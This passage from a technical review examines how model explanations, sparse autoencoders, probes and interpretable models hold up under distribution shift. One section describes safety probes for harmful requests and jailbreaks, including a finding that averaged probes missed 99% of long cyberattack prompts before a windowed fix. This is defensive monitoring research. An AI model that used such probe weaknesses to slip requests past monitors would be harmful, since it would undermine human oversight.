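In the third setting, some of this importance may be genuine, because adding watermarks to half the test pictures slightly lowered those networks' AUC, from 0.90 to 0.87. But the maps could not distinguish a network that depended on the watermark from one that had learned to ignore it. So if a hospital starts printing a new logo on its scans, a map that highlights the logo is weak evidence that the model uses it.

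Maps can also miss a cue that the model uses. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers trained a model on pictures of sheep and cows in which a red patch marked the sheep. On test pictures without the patch, the model often mistook sheep for cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the reason, because it can only highlight what is in the picture. The researchers found the patch by tracing the error back to the training pictures that had influenced it most.

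Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured both problems on X-rays of hands and knees and on pictures of dogs. They trained defective models that relied on a spurious cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) and sound models that did not. They then scored how similar each attribution map was to an ideal map that highlights only the cue, with 1 meaning identical.

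For hand X-rays with a tag, simple gradient maps scored 0.65 for the defective model and 0.56 for the sound model, although the sound model did not use the tag. For dog pictures, the sound model's maps scored higher than the defective model's, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. If the pictures contained no tag, the maps gave little indication that the model was defective. A blurred background was hard to find in any case.

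The researchers used a more direct test to decide which models were defective. They added the cue to pictures from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the cue. A model was defective if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time. Anyone who already suspects a cue can run the same test on a deployed model without using an explanation.

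A cue is harder to detect when nobody suspects it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation detect unknown cues and argues that some may be effective. But even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a person still has to notice it.

### Whether people notice

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model for recognizing dog breeds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

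| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, attribution maps and concept scores made people more hesitant about the defective model, but the median rating fell only to the middle of the scale. People clearly rejected the model only when they had both a warning and concept scores. Someone monitoring a deployed model usually has no such warning.

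*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested people's reactions to a shift directly in a much larger experiment, with 1,296 participants for each of three tasks. The first task was to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, the second was to predict whether one would reoffend within two years, and the third was to infer a person's profession from a short biography. The models had learned only from defendants above their mid-twenties or from longer biographies. Each participant judged ten cases like those in the training data and ten unlike them, such as younger defendants.

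The shift lowered the models' accuracy by about ten percentage points for defendants and seven for biographies. In the pretrial task, people agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often when the defendants were young. A likely reason is that the model's mistakes about young defendants were ones that people would not make themselves. It is less likely that the explanations helped people notice the shift, because participants who saw no predictions or explanations also gave the same wrong answers as the model less often when the defendants were young.

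Participants who saw predictions with explanations were more likely than unaided participants to make the same mistakes as the model about young defendants. The experiment had no group that saw predictions alone, so it can't show whether the explanations contributed to this. For biographies, assisted participants followed wrong predictions about equally often in familiar and unfamiliar cases.

Some participants could also edit a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. This did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions or improve accuracy compared with fixed explanations, but people found it more useful in both tasks about defendants. They were also more likely to say that age was important to their own decisions in one task, and that race and sex were in the other.

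Newer user studies give little reason to expect more from explanations:

- In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), 1,200 people identified biological species. AI assistance made them more accurate, but those who saw explanations copied the model's predictions more often, including the wrong ones.
- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with an attribution map as well. The last increase was not statistically significant.
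- *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting what a classifier would do than no explanation at all.

These studies examine ordinary errors rather than errors caused by a shift, but a shift makes errors more common. If explanations encourage people to accept wrong predictions, they will do more harm as the model gets worse.

A company can test its own staff with a design like that of *Fool Me Once?* (2024). In that study, 85 clinical participants saw 20 chest X-rays with each type of explanation and rated how far they agreed with the model's suggestions, some of which were wrong. To test the effect of shift, half the cases should come from the source distribution and half from the target, and one group should see predictions without explanations.

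### A checking procedure

The following checks can detect explanations that are unfaithful or stale. A faithful explanation of a model that is now wrong will still pass them, so the analyst should also measure the model's errors as soon as labels arrive.

1. **Fix the reference data.** Save the reference records with the model, along with a few hundred cases and their explanations. Recompute these explanations regularly. If the model and the method are unchanged, the values should be too, apart from any randomness in the method. A larger difference points to a fault in the software or the data pipeline.
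2. **Compare with a random baseline.** Replace the most important features in each case and measure how much the prediction changes. Do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen features. Repeat this for source and target cases, and compare the margins over random instead of the raw scores. A smaller margin on the target is a reason to examine the explanations more closely, although the model may also have started to draw on more features.
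3. **Compare with a resampling baseline.** Find out how much the explanations vary by chance. With the original reference applicant, the average contribution of employment is 0.375 in the source and 0.47 in the target. About 95% of random samples of 200 source applicants would give an average between 0.33 and 0.42, so chance is an unlikely explanation for 0.47. Since the tree and the reference are fixed, the change must come from the mix of applicants.
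4. **Recompute after retraining.** Generate new explanations whenever the model changes, and store each one with the version of the model that it describes. To find out whether the new data changed the important features, train several models on resampled old data and several on resampled new data. The difference between the two sets should be larger than the differences within each set.

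## Explaining a neural network's internals on new data

The lender could also have a language model read the comments on its application forms. At every layer, the model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers explain activations with tools fitted to a particular collection of text. If new text differs from that collection, the tools can describe the activations badly even though the model hasn't changed.

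### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

A sparse autoencoder stores each of its features as a direction, and these directions together form its dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a list of feature strengths, z, most of which are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations:

$$\hat{h} = Wz + b$$

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the use of many features. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, the loss is

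$$\mathcal{L} = \text{mean}\,(\hat{h}-h)^2 + \lambda\,\text{mean}\,|z|$$

A larger λ leaves fewer features active. A transcoder has the same kind of decoder, but its encoder takes the input of one of the network's processing blocks and its decoder reconstructs that block's output. Its features therefore describe a step in the network's computation.

The decoder can only rebuild directions that the dictionary contains. Suppose the dictionary covers the first two of three axes. The decoder can then reconstruct (2, 1, 0) perfectly, but it also turns (2, 1, 3) into (2, 1, 0), losing 9 of that vector's 14 units of squared length.

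An autoencoder's dictionary has a fixed size, so training fills it with common patterns. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that training on broad text leaves little room for specialized features. It reports that autoencoders trained only on medical text had more specific and more interpretable medical features than one trained on broad text.

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured the problem by explained variance, the share of the variation in a network's activations that the autoencoder's reconstruction captures. Their autoencoder for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, trained on educational web pages, explained 72% of the variance on general text, 57% on chemistry and 46% on Russian. A public autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B dropped only from 67% on general text to 66% on Russian, so the size of the drop depends on the particular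 network and autoencoder.

### Probes and features on new data

A reconstruction can be accurate and still lose the information an analyst needs. Researchers therefore also test whether they can predict a property of the text from the activations. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of all the activations, while an autoencoder probe uses only one or a few autoencoder features.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected autoencoder probes to transfer better than linear probes, because a probe with few features should have less opportunity to pick up misleading cues. They trained both kinds to recognize harmful requests, then tested them on other datasets and on unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training). The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and over 0.999 on the new data. Autoencoder probes with a single feature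 could not fit the training data, and those with about 20 features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new data.

The autoencoder's reconstruction was missing some of the relevant information. On familiar test data, a linear probe on the reconstruction had an AUC only 0.002 lower than one on the original activations, but on the new data it was 0.048 lower. Testing only on familiar data would have missed most of this loss.

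The comparison is somewhat unfair to autoencoders. One of the autoencoder's best features for telling the two training datasets apart responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before training the probes. Without the autoencoder, the linear probe might have learned them and transferred badly. Smith and colleagues are unsure why the autoencoder probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may not have learned the right ones.

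Other tests had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful* (2025) used eight datasets with covariate shift, such as translated text or historical figures replaced with cartoon characters. Ordinary logistic regression on the activations generally did better than autoencoder probes. Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection* argues that recent evaluations may underrate autoencoders because they mostly used clean labels and little distribution shift. This objection applies less to these two tests, which deliberately changed the data.

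Linear probes don't always transfer well to new data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for sparse autoencoder features that indicate whether a language model can answer a question. On the reading-comprehension questions used for training, linear probes were about 90% accurate and the best single features about 80%. On other kinds of question, the accuracy of both varied widely. For example, the linear probe did badly on questions about celebrities, while a few of the features did considerably better. There were good features for the other datasets, but the usual search missed them because it ranks features by accuracy on the training data.

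A probe can also fail because of how it combines token scores. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. For example, if 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and every other token scores −1, the average is 2 in a prompt of 200 tokens but −0.99 in one of 100,000.

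The researchers fixed this by averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average. The new probe also weights the tokens within each window. It missed 9% of short attacks and 3% of long ones, although it had never trained on long prompts. The activations still contained the signal, so changing how the probe combined them across tokens was enough.

It is less clear how to fix a probe that has learned the wrong signal. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for whether a statement is true failed on changes as simple as negation, perhaps because they had learned features that only correlate with truth. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a 37.9% drop in performance for probes of language proficiency, which tended to detect a text's language and topic rather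 than proficiency.

In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes trained on one grammatical phenomenon also worked on others. Accuracy was still 7% to 14% higher on the phenomenon used for training, depending on where in the sentence the activations came from. One successful transfer doesn't show that a probe for a different property will transfer too.

### Retraining, residual modules and the model's own text

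One remedy is to train the autoencoder on the new data. Smith and colleagues took an autoencoder trained on other text and fine-tuned it on conversations, which closed about half the gap between it and the linear probe. Training an autoencoder from scratch on conversations worked about equally well.

Fine-tuning can damage features that the analyst still needs. Koriagin and colleagues propose leaving the old autoencoder unchanged and training a small second one on its errors, h − ĥ. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. The next table gives the explained variance after they adapted the Qwen autoencoder to United Nations debates.

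| Method | General text | UN debates |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.719 | 0.695 |
| Residual module with 1,024 features | 0.719 | 0.774 |
| 1,024 new features in the same autoencoder | 0.716 | 0.774 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.515 | 0.850 |

Full fine-tuning is best if the network will only process debates. The residual module is safer for mixed data, and it leaves the old features and their labels unchanged. But adding the same number of features to the original autoencoder worked almost as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from the extra features rather than the separate module.

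A third approach uses no outside data. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained the autoencoder on text that the network generated from an empty prompt. They argue that training on unfamiliar text produces features that reflect the dataset more than the network. To test this, they trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values and counted how many features in one had a close match in the other.

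For a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, 29% of features matched after training on the model's own text, compared with 13% to 22% after training on three instruction datasets. For the 1.4-billion-parameter version, two of the three instruction datasets did as well as the model's own text. Ordinary web text, which researchers normally use, usually gave slightly more matches than the model's own text.

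In five of seven models, the autoencoders trained on the model's own text had fewer "fake features", which are features that respond to more than 10% of random token sequences. This is useful for describing a network in general, but the text a network generates may not resemble what users will send it. If applicants start to write in Russian, an autoencoder trained on English text that the network generated may lack the features needed to explain how the network processes their applications.

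### The faithfulness gap

These remedies add or retrain features without explaining why the old ones fit badly. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. The activations vary mostly along a few directions, and a shift changes those directions while the dictionary still points along the old ones.

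To find the main directions in the target data, they compute the second-moment matrix, the average of hhᵀ over the target activations. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the average squared length of the activations along that direction. The r directions with the largest eigenvalues span the active subspace. Let Π_Q be the matrix that projects an activation onto this subspace, and let Π_dec do the same for the r main directions of the dictionary. The faithfulness gap is

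$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_Q - \Pi_{\text{dec}} \rVert_F$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is 0 if the two subspaces coincide and can't exceed √(2r).

The cost of a gap is the extra squared error from projecting the target activations onto the dictionary's subspace instead of the active one. If λ₁ to λ_d are the eigenvalues in decreasing order, the paper proves that

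$$\frac{\lambda_r-\lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; \text{excess loss} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

Take two dimensions with r = 1, target eigenvalues 4 and 1, and a dictionary direction 30 degrees away from the main target direction. The projection matrices are

$$\Pi_Q = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Pi_{\text{dec}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.75 & 0.43\\ 0.43 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

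The squared gap is the sum of the squared entries of their difference, which is 0.5. The dictionary direction captures 4 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25 = 3.25 of the total of 5, so it loses 1.75. The best direction loses 1, so the excess loss is 0.75. Both bounds also equal (4 − 1)/2 × 0.5 = 0.75, because with two dimensions and r = 1 there is only one difference between eigenvalues.

With more dimensions, the bounds can be far apart. Suppose the eigenvalues are 100, 2 and 1, and r = 2. If the dictionary's subspace contains the first direction but tilts 30 degrees from the second toward the third, the excess loss is 0.25. If it contains the second direction but tilts 30 degrees from the first toward the third, the excess loss is 24.75. The squared gap is 0.5 in both cases, so the gap alone is a poor predictor of a misaligned dictionary's excess loss.

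A second result limits how far the active subspace can move between source and target. With M_P and M_Q as the two second-moment matrices, the distance is at most

$$\frac{2}{\lambda_r(M_P)-\lambda_{r+1}(M_P)}\,\lVert M_Q-M_P\rVert_F$$

If the source in the two-dimensional case also has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and its main direction is aligned with the dictionary's, the bound is 1.41 and the true distance is 0.71. A large change in the second moments doesn't have to create a gap. For example, doubling every activation quadruples the second-moment matrix but doesn't change the active subspace.

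### Rotating and refitting the dictionary

The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE) changes the decoder but not the encoder, so the same features respond to a given input with the same strengths as before. It needs activations from the target data but no labels, and it has two steps.

The first step rotates the dictionary into the active subspace. With U_dec and U_Q as matrices whose columns are the main directions of the dictionary and of the target data, the new dictionary is

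$$\widetilde{W} = U_Q\,T\,U_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\,W$$

From right to left, U_decᵀ keeps only the part of each feature that lies in the dictionary's main subspace, T rotates it (possibly with a reflection), and U_Q places it in the active subspace. The method uses the T that keeps the dictionary closest to the original. In the two-dimensional case, a feature along the dictionary's main direction turns by 30 degrees to match the target. A feature at right angles to that direction becomes zero, so it no longer contributes to the reconstruction, though it can still respond to an input.

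The second step refits the decoder to N target examples by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert h_i-Wz_i-b\rVert^2+\lambda_1\lVert (I-\Pi_Q)W\rVert_F^2+\lambda_2\lVert W-\widetilde{W}\rVert_F^2$$

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are penalty weights, not eigenvalues. The first term improves the reconstruction, the second discourages directions outside the active subspace, and the third keeps the dictionary close to the rotated one. The problem is a form of ridge regression, so an exact formula gives the solution without iterative training.

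The refit usually used 2,048 activation vectors, while the dictionaries had 24,576 features for GPT-2 Small and 65,536 for Pythia-1.4B. Many features may never activate in such a small sample. Those features keep their directions from the first step, so the refit can't correct any errors the rotation introduced in them.

### Results on three language models

Lim and colleagues ran tests on three kinds of new text: web pages from after the models' training, financial filings, and prompts designed to induce false answers. They adapted the comprehensiveness measure by removing the 32 most important features instead of words and normalizing by the effect of removing all features. The table gives the results for transcoders on two of the three kinds of text.

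| Method | GPT-2, filings | GPT-2, false-answer prompts | Pythia, filings | Pythia, false-answer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.03 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| Retraining on the new data | 1.03 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 1.39 |
| Residual module | 1.54 | 0.92 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Training on the model's own text | 1.13 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 1.17 |
| GAE | 1.62 | 0.96 | 1.65 | 1.69 |

GAE also had the highest comprehensiveness on the newer web pages. For sparse autoencoders, it came first in five of six tests, and retraining narrowly beat it in the other. A single GAE run took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2, compared with about 39 minutes for retraining, and 2.9 seconds for Pythia, compared with about four hours. The GAE times don't include the search for good settings.

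Higher comprehensiveness scores do not always mean better explanations. Suppose removing all the features lowers the predicted token's score from 10 to 6, while removing only the top 32 lowers it to 3.5. Comprehensiveness is then 6.5/4 = 1.63. It exceeds 1 because the remaining features together lower the token's score, and it's not clear that such an explanation is more faithful than one with a comprehensiveness of 1. The comparison also has no baseline of randomly chosen features, even though tests on text classifiers have shown that scores for random features can change under shift too.

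The choice of settings probably favored GAE as well. The researchers chose them separately for each kind of text, partly by checking comprehensiveness on held-out examples, whereas retraining optimizes reconstruction and sparsity. Comprehensiveness and reconstruction can conflict. In one test, GAE's comprehensiveness was highest with only 512 target activations, where its reconstruction was worst.

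The gain was much smaller on Llama-3.1-8B. On the false-answer prompts, GAE raised the comprehensiveness of a public autoencoder from 0.7892 to 0.7936, while fine-tuning raised it to 0.7913. The result comes from a single random seed, so such a small difference could be due to chance. The reduction in running time is more convincing, since GAE took about 30 seconds and fine-tuning almost five and a half hours.

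### Does closing the gap make explanations more faithful?

If misalignment were the main cause of poor explanations, correcting it should improve them. Lim and colleagues tested each step of GAE separately on the GPT-2 transcoder with the false-answer prompts.

| Version | Faithfulness gap | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitting only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
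| Both steps | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotation alone eliminated the gap, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting alone left most of the gap but achieved half of the full method's improvement. The size of the gap therefore does not predict comprehensiveness, though rotation is a useful starting point for the refit.

This does not contradict the proofs, which bound the reconstruction error from projecting activations onto a subspace. Comprehensiveness depends instead on how individual features affect the output. The paper's appendix bounds how much comprehensiveness can change if the same features remain the most important, but states that the bound does not show whether comprehensiveness improves. Drawing on evidence from probes, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* also warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on other tasks.

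Rotation may have performed so badly because it discarded too much. In this test it compressed 24,576 feature directions into 32 of the 768 dimensions. For the GPT-2 autoencoders, the researchers kept 512 dimensions and used rotation alone. Comprehensiveness rose on all three kinds of text, for example from 0.67 to 0.81 on filings. Rotation can therefore help, but the ablation shows that a gap of zero is not enough.

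Much of the gap also exists before any shift. With r = 64, the largest possible gap is 11.31. Moving from source data to filings raised the GPT-2 transcoder's gap from 5.89 to 9.79, but raised the GPT-2 autoencoder's gap only from 9.76 to 10.98. The geometric explanation fits transcoders better, because these autoencoders were already badly aligned on source data.

GAE improved comprehensiveness even on held-out text from the source distribution, from 1.01 to 1.11 for the GPT-2 transcoder and from 0.75 to 0.82 for the Pythia transcoder. The researchers attribute this to small differences between any sample and the full training data, but refitting the decoder could also raise the score regardless of shift. The gains under shift were larger, so shift probably accounts for some of the benefit, but an analyst should measure the gain on source data before crediting GAE with correcting a shift.

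### Whether a feature keeps its meaning

A feature's meaning depends on which inputs activate it and how it affects the network's output. GAE keeps the encoder fixed, so the same inputs activate the feature, but it moves the feature's direction, which changes the feature's effect on the output. A label based on the texts that activate a feature could therefore remain accurate even though the feature's effect has changed.

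The faithfulness gap compares whole subspaces, so it can't detect such a change. In the first step of GAE, every choice of T closes the gap equally well, even one that scrambles the features. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves a related result for a simple linear autoencoder. Rotating its dictionary within the subspace leaves every reconstruction the same but changes the individual features.

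Suppose one feature separates two classes perfectly and a second is pure noise. After a rotation of 45 degrees, each new feature is an equal mixture of signal and noise. A probe that uses both features loses no accuracy, but neither feature separates the classes as well as the original one did. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that individual features are still useful.

For a prompt where GPT-2 predicts "American", Lim and colleagues multiplied each feature's strength by how far its direction raises or lowers the score of a given word, then compared the results for 20 nationality words and ten unrelated words. They picked the three features with the largest effect on the correct answer under GAE, which made a favorable result likely. Together, these features favored the unrelated words by 0.55 before the adaptation and the nationality words by 1.39 afterwards.

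A second test avoided this problem by using the original transcoder on source data to choose nine features, three each for nationalities, first names and professions. On unseen false-answer prompts, 93% to 96% of the feature effects kept their sign, and the effects before and after had correlations of 0.86 to 0.93. The average effect rose slightly in all three groups (from 1.31 to 1.39 for nationalities). These features mostly kept their roles, but nine features with clear meanings are a small sample from a dictionary of 24,576. Features that rarely respond to the new data may have changed more.

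Labels can also fail when the autoencoder hasn't changed. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, to change a text's form while keeping its meaning. The experiment used 300 sentences and the language model Gemma-3-27B. Karne selected features that responded to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content, such as a topic. If the labels were right, these features should also have responded to the Serbian translation.

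The features failed to respond to Serbian up to four times as often as to reworded English. That figure is an upper bound because Karne had selected features that already worked in English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this bias. Features failed up to 1.35 times as often on Cyrillic as on Latin text, though the sentences differed only in script.

A feature's label does not show which data it is accurate for. A lender that uses a feature labelled "financial hardship" to monitor comments should collect comments from the target data that a person has judged to describe hardship, and check how many activate the feature. If the lender has also adapted the decoder, it should remove the feature and compare the effect on the network's output with the effect before the adaptation.

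## Using interpretable models on new data and adapting them

The lender can correct its tree in seconds by replacing the prediction of 0.6 for low-income workers with 0.4. Supporters of interpretable models often say that the models' faults are easy to find and correct, and some also say that the models lose less accuracy when the data shift. A model can have one advantage without the other. The tree is easy to correct, but its share of wrong decisions still rose from 23% to 42%.

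### Simple models on unfamiliar data

Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, compared simple and complex models on nine scientific datasets, with targets such as the melting points of compounds and the weights of fish. Their simple model is a straight line that uses a single feature. To find this feature, they multiplied two to five randomly chosen columns, transformed by powers or logarithms, and repeated this 500,000 times. They kept the product with the strongest linear correlation with the target. For the strength of concrete, one such feature was

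$$\frac{\text{cement}^{1/2}\cdot \text{age}^{1/4}}{\text{fine aggregate}^{1/2}\cdot \text{water}^{3/2}}$$

An engineer can read from this that older concrete with more cement and less water is stronger.

The black boxes were random forests and neural networks that used all the original columns. The researchers tested every model on randomly chosen records and then on clusters of records that were missing from the training data. They divided each model's typical error by the standard deviation of the true values, so a score of 0 is perfect and a score of 1 is about as bad as always predicting the average.

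| Test data | Median error, straight line | Median error, black boxes | Splits won by black boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random records | 0.67 | 0.33 | 87% |
| New clusters | 0.81 | 0.77 | 60% |

The straight lines lost less accuracy, but they were less accurate to begin with. The black boxes were still slightly more accurate on new clusters. The lines were almost always more accurate for fish weight and the heat capacity of molecules, where the best single feature explained more than 85% of the variation in the target.

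The experimental setup also gave the linear models an advantage. Muckley and colleagues chose each feature using a separate set of clusters, which favored relations that carry over from one cluster to another. The black boxes did not use the data from those clusters and ran with default settings. Adding the chosen feature to their inputs improved their performance on new clusters or left it unchanged in most cases.

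A generalized additive model adds up one curve per feature, and sometimes a surface for each pair of features. This makes it more flexible than a straight line, and a person can still plot each part separately. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) compared such a model with LightGBM, a gradient-boosted tree model. They cut a connected region out of the middle of each of 40 datasets, trained both models on the rest and tested them on the removed region. The additive model's performance fell less than LightGBM's (p = 0.006).

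The researchers attribute this to the smoothness of the curves. If the target equals x and the training data cover the ranges 0 to 1 and 2 to 3, trees predict about 1 in the first half of the gap and about 2 in the second half, so they are wrong by up to 0.5. A smooth curve can continue straight across the gap.

This is good evidence for additive models when the inputs shift into a gap in the training data. It does not cover concept shift, because the relation between inputs and target stayed the same. The comparison included only one black box, LightGBM. The model is also less readable than one might expect of an additive model, because with 30 features it has 435 pairs, each with its own surface.

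*Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) also reports a favorable result for an interpretable model, one that predicts the emotions in a piece of music. The model lost less accuracy than two black boxes on recordings altered to fool the models, and about as little as networks trained to resist such attacks. But these attacks are designed to exploit a model's weaknesses, so the result may not carry over to a new genre of music.

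### Models that select words before predicting

A select-then-predict model picks some of the words in a text, then classifies the text from those words alone. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested two such models on the same review datasets they used to test post-hoc explanations. HardKuma trains the selector and the classifier together. FRESH uses an attribution method to choose the words and then trains a new classifier on them. The next table shows their average scores over the six familiar datasets and the 12 combinations with new data. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, on a scale from 0 to 100.

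| Model | Familiar data, full text | Familiar data, selected words | New data, full text | New data, selected words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardKuma | 78.0 | 75.4 | 63.0 | 60.8 |
| FRESH with scaled attention | 81.7 | 78.8 | 75.3 | 69.9 |

HardKuma scored about 2.5 points below its full-text counterpart on familiar data and about 2 points below it on new data, so selecting words made little difference to how well the model handled the shift. FRESH fell further behind on new data, mainly because of the model trained on Yelp reviews. That model scored 59.3 on SST, compared with 86.8 for the full-text model.

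The researchers found no significant difference between HardKuma and the full-text model in nine of the 12 combinations. For FRESH with its two best attribution methods, this was true in five. Each score averages only five runs, so a real difference could go undetected. A match can also mean that both models failed. When trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, HardKuma scored 47.2 and the full-text model 41.0. Random guessing would score about 50 if the two classes were equally common.

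The advantage of these models is that the classifier receives only the selected words, so the explanation shows exactly which words it had to work with. On IMDB, HardKuma kept just 1.9% of the text. But the selection doesn't show why the selector chose those words or how the classifier combined them. The deletion tests also don't reliably show which attribution method to use in FRESH. Only four of the correlations between a method's test scores and FRESH's accuracy were statistically significant.

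### Seeing and correcting a fault

A well-known example of a fault that people found by reading a model comes from pneumonia care. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment helped them survive. The researchers decided not to use their most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned the same pattern along with others that nobody could find.

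In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model that included pairs of features. The model also learned the asthma pattern, but this time doctors could see it in a plot and remove it.

The danger is that using the model would itself cause a shift. If doctors sent asthma patients home because of its prediction, those patients would no longer get the treatment that had kept them alive, and P(Y | X) would change. Testing the model on past records would not reveal this. Finding the problem required someone to read the model and know how hospitals treat asthma.

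Concept bottleneck models extend this kind of inspection to images. The model first scores human-readable concepts, such as "webbed feet", and then predicts the class from the scores. In a common design,

$$f(x) = W C\,\phi(x) + b$$

Here φ(x) is the list of features that a large pretrained network computes from image x. Each row of C is the direction of one concept, so Cφ(x) gives the concept scores. W sets how much each concept counts toward each class, and b is a constant.

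*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tested whether people can repair a concept bottleneck model by editing its concepts. The models classified birds as land birds or waterbirds, and many had learned to rely on the background. Retraining the final layer on bird-related concepts alone raised accuracy in the worst-performing groups by 6 to 13 percentage points, while retraining it on background concepts alone lowered accuracy in those groups by 8 to 12 points.

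Deleting the background concepts without retraining had very different effects on different groups. For one kind of bottleneck, accuracy rose by 40 points for land birds on water but fell by 53 points for waterbirds on water. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model calls a bird a waterbird if

$$3 \times \text{water} + 1 \times \text{webbed feet} - 2 > 0$$

where each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A land bird on water scores 1, so the model gets it wrong. Without the water term it scores −2, which is right. But a waterbird on water falls from 2 to −1, because the constant still assumes that water will add 3 points. An editor therefore needs to refit the rest of the model and check every group separately.

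### When the concept detectors fail

Editing helps only if the concept scores are right. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* by running three bottleneck models on corrupted images from ImageNet and the bird dataset CUB. They used ten types of corruption, including noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. The table gives averages at the most severe level.

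| Source of the concepts | ImageNet accuracy, clean to corrupted | ImageNet images whose top concept changed | CUB accuracy, clean to corrupted | CUB images whose top concept changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops of training images | 70% to 27% | 91% | 76% to 16% | 100% |
| Text, label-free method | 75% to 35% | 83% | 75% to 23% | 94% |
| Text, post-hoc method | 72% to 32% | 82% | 78% to 29% | 89% |

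The underlying features changed much less than the ranking of the concepts. On ImageNet, the features of clean and corrupted images had an average cosine similarity of 0.72. The ranking changed more partly because the models divide each concept score by its usual spread, which magnifies small changes. For one picture of a cockatoo, missing pixels lowered the top concept's raw score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The usual spread was only 0.00003, so the standardized score fell from 4.4 to 1.6 and the model predicted an egret.

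A monitor that tracked only the overall size of the raw scores would not have detected the problem in the model that uses image crops, because that size changed by less than 0.1%. The explanation would still have been faithful in the technical sense, because the listed concepts did produce the wrong prediction, even though they no longer described the picture.

A linear classifier on the same features, without concepts, was more accurate than all three bottlenecks on both clean and corrupted images. This is strong evidence that a concept layer alone does not make a model robust.

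Some concepts were much more stable than others. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues measured how much each concept's score changed between clean and corrupted copies of the training images, then retrained the final layer on the most stable concepts. At medium severity, this raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and 1.8 to 9.5 points on CUB, while using the same number of randomly chosen concepts never helped. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.6 points. An operator must be able to imitate the expected corruption to use this method, but the imitation need not be exact, since leaving one type of corruption out of the measurements gave comparable results.

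### Domain adaptation

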